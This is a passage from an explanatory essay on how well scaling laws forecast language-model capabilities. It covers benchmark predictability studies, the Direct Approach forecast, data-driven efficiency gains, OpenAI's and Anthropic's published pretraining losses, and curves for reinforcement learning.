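For each question, they measured how strongly the result at each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Step 2 does not change a rank correlation. After step 3, only about 40 per cent of the questions were still above 0.75, and step 4 weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

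Performance becomes harder to predict at step 3, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2 per cent to the right answer and 1 per cent to each of three wrong answers. The right answer has a 40 per cent share of the total, and the model chooses it. A larger model assigns 10 per cent to the right answer, 15 per cent to one wrong answer, and 5 per cent to the other two combined. The right answer is five times as likely as before, but its share has dropped to 33 per cent and the model gets the question wrong. A scaling law for the right answer alone cannot predict this. A forecaster also needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

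This finding also qualifies the 2023 argument, because a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict. The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, but it also uses the probabilities of the wrong answers, and it did not restore the correlation with compute.

### How many benchmarks follow a curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how many of the 46 tasks in an earlier study were predictable, meaning that performance was close to a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39 per cent) were. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to show a curve, or showed no trend.

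Small changes in the set-up could change how loss appeared to relate to performance on a task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, models trained on two different web datasets showed the same relationship when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code, one dataset appeared much better than the other. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the same change reversed which dataset looked better. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one study and a regular one in another, though the studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss. At least some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments rather than from the abilities they test.

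Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The team, at Apple, left loss out and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. Under this formula, accuracy can rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off as compute grows. For example, if ten times the compute halves −ln(Q), a score of 1 per cent will rise to 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 per cent after successive tenfold increases.

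In one study, researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, using 20 training tokens per parameter in the main test. They fitted a formula for predicting benchmark accuracy directly from compute, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Direct prediction was also more accurate than the usual two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, and so adds the errors of both stages.

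On ARC-Challenge, the error was only 0.7 points, although Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues had found a weak link with compute for most of its questions. The two results are compatible because a benchmark score averages many questions, and erratic changes on single questions can cancel out. The disagreement with Lourie, Hu and Cho is partly about definitions. They counted a task as predictable only if its improvement fitted a straight line, and classed S-shaped improvement as irregular, while the Apple formula allows for an S shape.

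But the Apple test was also easier in two ways. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit because those results were too noisy, so their method cannot predict when a model will first rise above chance. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast.

A third approach drops the fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy will develop, using the published records of 144 training runs on 24 datasets. The network predicts accuracy over the last 80 per cent of a run from the accuracies in the first 20 per cent and the probabilities the language model gives to individual words in a sample of text. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the standard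 method, which fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The researchers had given the standard method an advantage by supplying it with the true future loss.

Comparisons between versions of the predictor suggest that this is because averaging the words' probabilities discards much of what the loss could reveal about particular abilities. On eight of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, a version that saw only past accuracies beat one that also saw the average probability the model gave to the text. A version that saw every word's probability beat both on all ten. The predictor also worked on model families it had not trained on, including one with up to 12 billion parameters. However, it needs data from the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but cannot forecast a model before its training starts.

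### The same loss with different training data

An average loss can mean different things for different models. Suppose one model has trained mostly on code and another mostly on novels. They may have the same average loss on a mixed collection of text, but one will be better at programming. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured how much this matters. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), they compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed a single curve:

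L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the irreducible losses on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Model size and optimizer settings had little or no effect on the curve, and a different tokenizer usually moved it only slightly. Even Mamba, which works quite differently from a transformer, stayed close to the transformer's curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from a dataset shifted it a little.

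Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In their account, loss fully captures capability only as long as the training data stay fixed. They mostly assume this relationship, but they also check it on two transformer designs that differ in where they place one type of layer. On several easy benchmarks, models of both designs fell on the same line when accuracy was plotted against loss. A developer comparing designs on fixed data can therefore choose the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing which abilities come with that loss.

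The condition may be too strict in some respects and too loose in others. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of expanding a limited dataset and found that all the models fell on one curve of capability against loss, so not every change to the data alters that relationship. However, the study averaged capability over five benchmarks, which could hide differences between tasks. On the other hand, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2023 work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on downstream tasks.

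Whether the training data were held fixed would explain much of the conflict between the studies. When the data stay the same, a model probably improves on different kinds of text in roughly the same order every time, so its average loss is a good guide to how much it has improved. Training on different data changes that order. Most of the encouraging results come from models trained on the same data with the same methods, and the clearest reversals in the work of Lourie, Hu and Cho appeared when they compared models trained on different datasets.

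Even on fixed data, a forecaster faces a harder problem than a developer choosing between designs. Two models with the same loss may have the same abilities, but the forecaster needs to know which abilities a model will have at a loss no model has yet reached. Accuracy can stay flat over a wide range of falling loss before it rises, and small models show only the flat part.

One experiment could show how much of the disagreement remains under matching conditions. Researchers would train a series of models on one fixed dataset, over a wide range of loss, and test them on all 46 tasks from the 2025 study. They would register a forecast for each task before training the largest model, then repeat the exercise with a different dataset. If most of the tasks became predictable within each series, the figure of 39 per cent would mainly reflect mixed data, narrow ranges of loss and the requirement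 that the trend be a straight line. If most did not, the twelve benchmarks in the Apple study would look like a favourable selection. The second series would also show how much of a forecast still holds when the data changes, which matters because developers keep changing their training data.

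## Can scaling laws say when new capabilities will arrive?

Forecasters who argue that AI progress is predictable reason that training compute grows at a known rate, loss falls predictably as compute grows, and capability depends on loss. The growth of compute should then determine when a new ability will arrive. The benchmark studies cast doubt on the link between loss and capability. The assumption about compute growth is also weak, because a scaling law gives the loss of a training run of a given size but not the year in which a developer will carry out that run.

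### Turning compute into dates

A dated forecast needs two more numbers: the growth of training compute, and the growth of efficiency, meaning how much less compute newer methods need for the same result. Suppose compute multiplies by g each year and efficiency by h. After t years, a training run does the work of (gh)^t of today's runs. Putting this into the power law gives:

L(t) = E + R₀ · (gh)^(−αt)

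Here R₀ is today's reducible loss and α is the exponent for compute. The reducible loss now shrinks by the same percentage every year. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, α is about 0.18 when developers split compute optimally, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The waiting time depends on the growth rates, and the table uses made-up values for these.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Time to halve the reducible loss |
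|---|---|---|
| 2 times | none | 5.6 years |
| 4 times | none | 2.8 years |
| 4 times | 3 times | 1.6 years |

Every row uses the same scaling law, yet the dates differ by four years. The growth rates depend on budgets, chip supplies and research results, which are not part of a scaling law.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2023. Its *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI with dramatic effects on scientific progress and economic growth. The model builds on a framework by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who used scaling laws to bound the compute such a system would need.

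Reducible loss, the gap between a model's loss L and its floor E, also measures how hard it is to tell the model's text from a person's. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely a person and a model are to write each token. Each token of human text raises the natural logarithm of the judge's odds that the author is human by L − E on average. Moving from even odds to 10 to 1 requires an increase of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the judge needs about 2.3/(L − E) tokens. For Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of 0.157, that is about 15 tokens. The judge needs longer passages as loss approaches its floor.

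*Now this is forecasting* explains that the Direct Approach then counts a model as having reached human level at scientific tasks if nobody can tell its output from a human scientist's. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a model could do good science in a style that no human would use, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

The bound is extremely sensitive to its inputs, such as how perceptive readers are. Suppose the task is a paper of 10,000 tokens. To keep the ideal judge below odds of 10 to 1, the reducible loss must fall to 0.00023, which takes about 5 × 10³⁹ operations if the corrected Chinchilla formula still holds at that scale. Real readers are less perceptive, and if a human expert needs 50 times as much text, a reducible loss of 0.0115 is enough. That takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ operations, less than a three-billionth of the first figure.

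Epoch combined its distribution of compute requirements with projections of computing power and algorithmic progress. Its default inputs gave a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 per cent chance of arrival by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch cautioned that these inputs extend historical trends and that the outputs are not its staff's all-things-considered views. Barnett had introduced the method in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* as "a very speculative framework".

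Participants in XPT, a forecasting tournament on existential risks, thought transformative AI much less likely than the model did, even when the model used their own inputs. With inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, the model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 65 and 16 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from doubts about the method or about factors outside it, rather than from different views on the inputs.

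### Better data moves the curve

The Direct Approach had to assume a rate of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured where past gains in efficiency came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training dataset and a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings). They then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and much more carefully filtered collection.

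Patel and Han compared models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the training data varied and comparing losses on one fixed text would have been misleading. At the largest budget, better data raised compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over six years, and better models raised it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold, or nearly doubled every year.

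Each scaling curve describes one training recipe on one kind of data, so such gains in efficiency shift the curve. After a 12-fold gain, every result needs a twelfth of the compute. A forecaster who relied on the 2019 curve would have predicted each result too late, even with a perfect forecast of computing budgets. New data can also change which abilities a model has at a given loss, because the link between loss and abilities is reliable only while the training data stay the same.

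The experiments used about one 58,000th of Gopher's compute, and Patel and Han doubt that the 12-to-3.7 split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from careful filtering, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. They also argue that better model designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment at a fixed small budget cannot detect. They did not test synthetic data, which is text generated by models and could matter a great deal if developers run short of new human text.

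Evidence from Anthropic suggests that efficiency matters at the frontier too. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss of Anthropic's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) describes the publication in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It also reports a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far less. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 170 times what Gopher used five years earlier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, although it would still need vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of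 training. A forecast based on the size of the largest training run would miss most of that progress.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a forecast that was not based on compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have finished pretraining but no later stage. OpenAI measured it on code from its codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

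Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns each figure into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's forecast window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The typical probability is only ten percentage points higher for a model that made mathematical discoveries than for the model behind the first ChatGPT. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models enter the window from 0.68 to 0.70, which would raise the typical probability by another three or four points.

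The forecast is vague about which capabilities will arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The past pairings of loss and ability were observed after the fact, and three are too few to show what the next reduction in loss will bring. Pachocki also gives no date for the window, though he thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI itself to contribute to those advances.

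OpenAI's graph plots loss against release or evaluation dates, so it does not show a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence that pretraining still yields gains, but wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller runs because it knew how much compute GPT-4 would use. Without knowing how much compute the newer models used, outsiders cannot separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

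### A sevenfold change of pace

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

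The predicted date depends on which line is extrapolated. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window, would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's internal model had already reached 0.732 in November. From there, reaching 0.70 would take about 17 months at the earlier rate and two and a half months at the later one.

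The same arithmetic shows that extending a trend line can give a badly wrong date. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. At the fast rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, so it would have been roughly 0.88 in February 2026. A forecaster who extended the slow trend from that point would have expected a loss of 0.76 in 2031, more than four years too late.

Part of the change of pace could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokenizer covers the same text with 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss rises from, say, 0.86 to 0.905. That rise would hide two years of progress at the slow rate and make the early trend look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall since February.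 OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

A second possible explanation is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code faster than on other text. The philosopher Toby Ord and others suspect that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The best evidence on this point comes from Ivanov (2026), *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which measured the loss of 19 other models, all with downloadable weights, on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly affected the paper's results.

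Anthropic's figures also make it less likely that the faster progress is purely an artefact. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. The two companies' separate measurements both show faster progress in 2026, although Anthropic's acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's. Neither series shows how long the faster rate will last.

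### Gains that loss does not measure

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scores well. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this training or, as Pachocki acknowledges, the benefit of reasoning step by step before answering. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but considers loss alone a poor basis for a limit.

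His evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, and the loss values come from OpenAI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who used loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

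Loss and capability also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was barely falling at the time. When the loss began to fall much faster in 2026, METR found no acceleration of similar size in the ECI. Neither scale has a fixed practical meaning, so a sevenfold change in one need not produce a sevenfold change in the other. Still, a forecaster watching only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration in capability and probably overestimated any acceleration in 2026.

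Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore have missed about half of that improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this share is 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

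Kaplan also objects that if loss became a binding limit, developers could make their models' loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training towards a different objective. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss but can be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan expects a cap would also push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. In either case, the past relationship between loss and capability would become a less reliable guide to future capabilities.

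Losses from different companies' models are not comparable because, as Mowshowitz points out, they depend on the tokenizer and the dataset. Losses of 0.237 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra therefore do not show that Fable predicts text three times as well. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 has no direct equivalent for Claude unless both companies test their models on the same text and adjust for their tokenizers.

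### Curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can follow predictable curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the pass rate on held-out problems grows with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9 per cent of the possible gain and ten times C_mid gives 91 per cent. The curve correctly predicted the later progress of a run that used 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only let the model approach it sooner.

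The formula's shape limits how early such a forecast can begin. When C is far below C_mid, the gain is close to (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B, a simple power law. A high ceiling with a large C_mid and a low ceiling with a small C_mid can then produce the same early results, so a forecaster cannot tell them apart until the curve starts to bend. Each fit also applies to only one base model, training method and kind of problem. Anthropic alone runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心, and a curve for mathematics problems does not give the ceiling for the rest.
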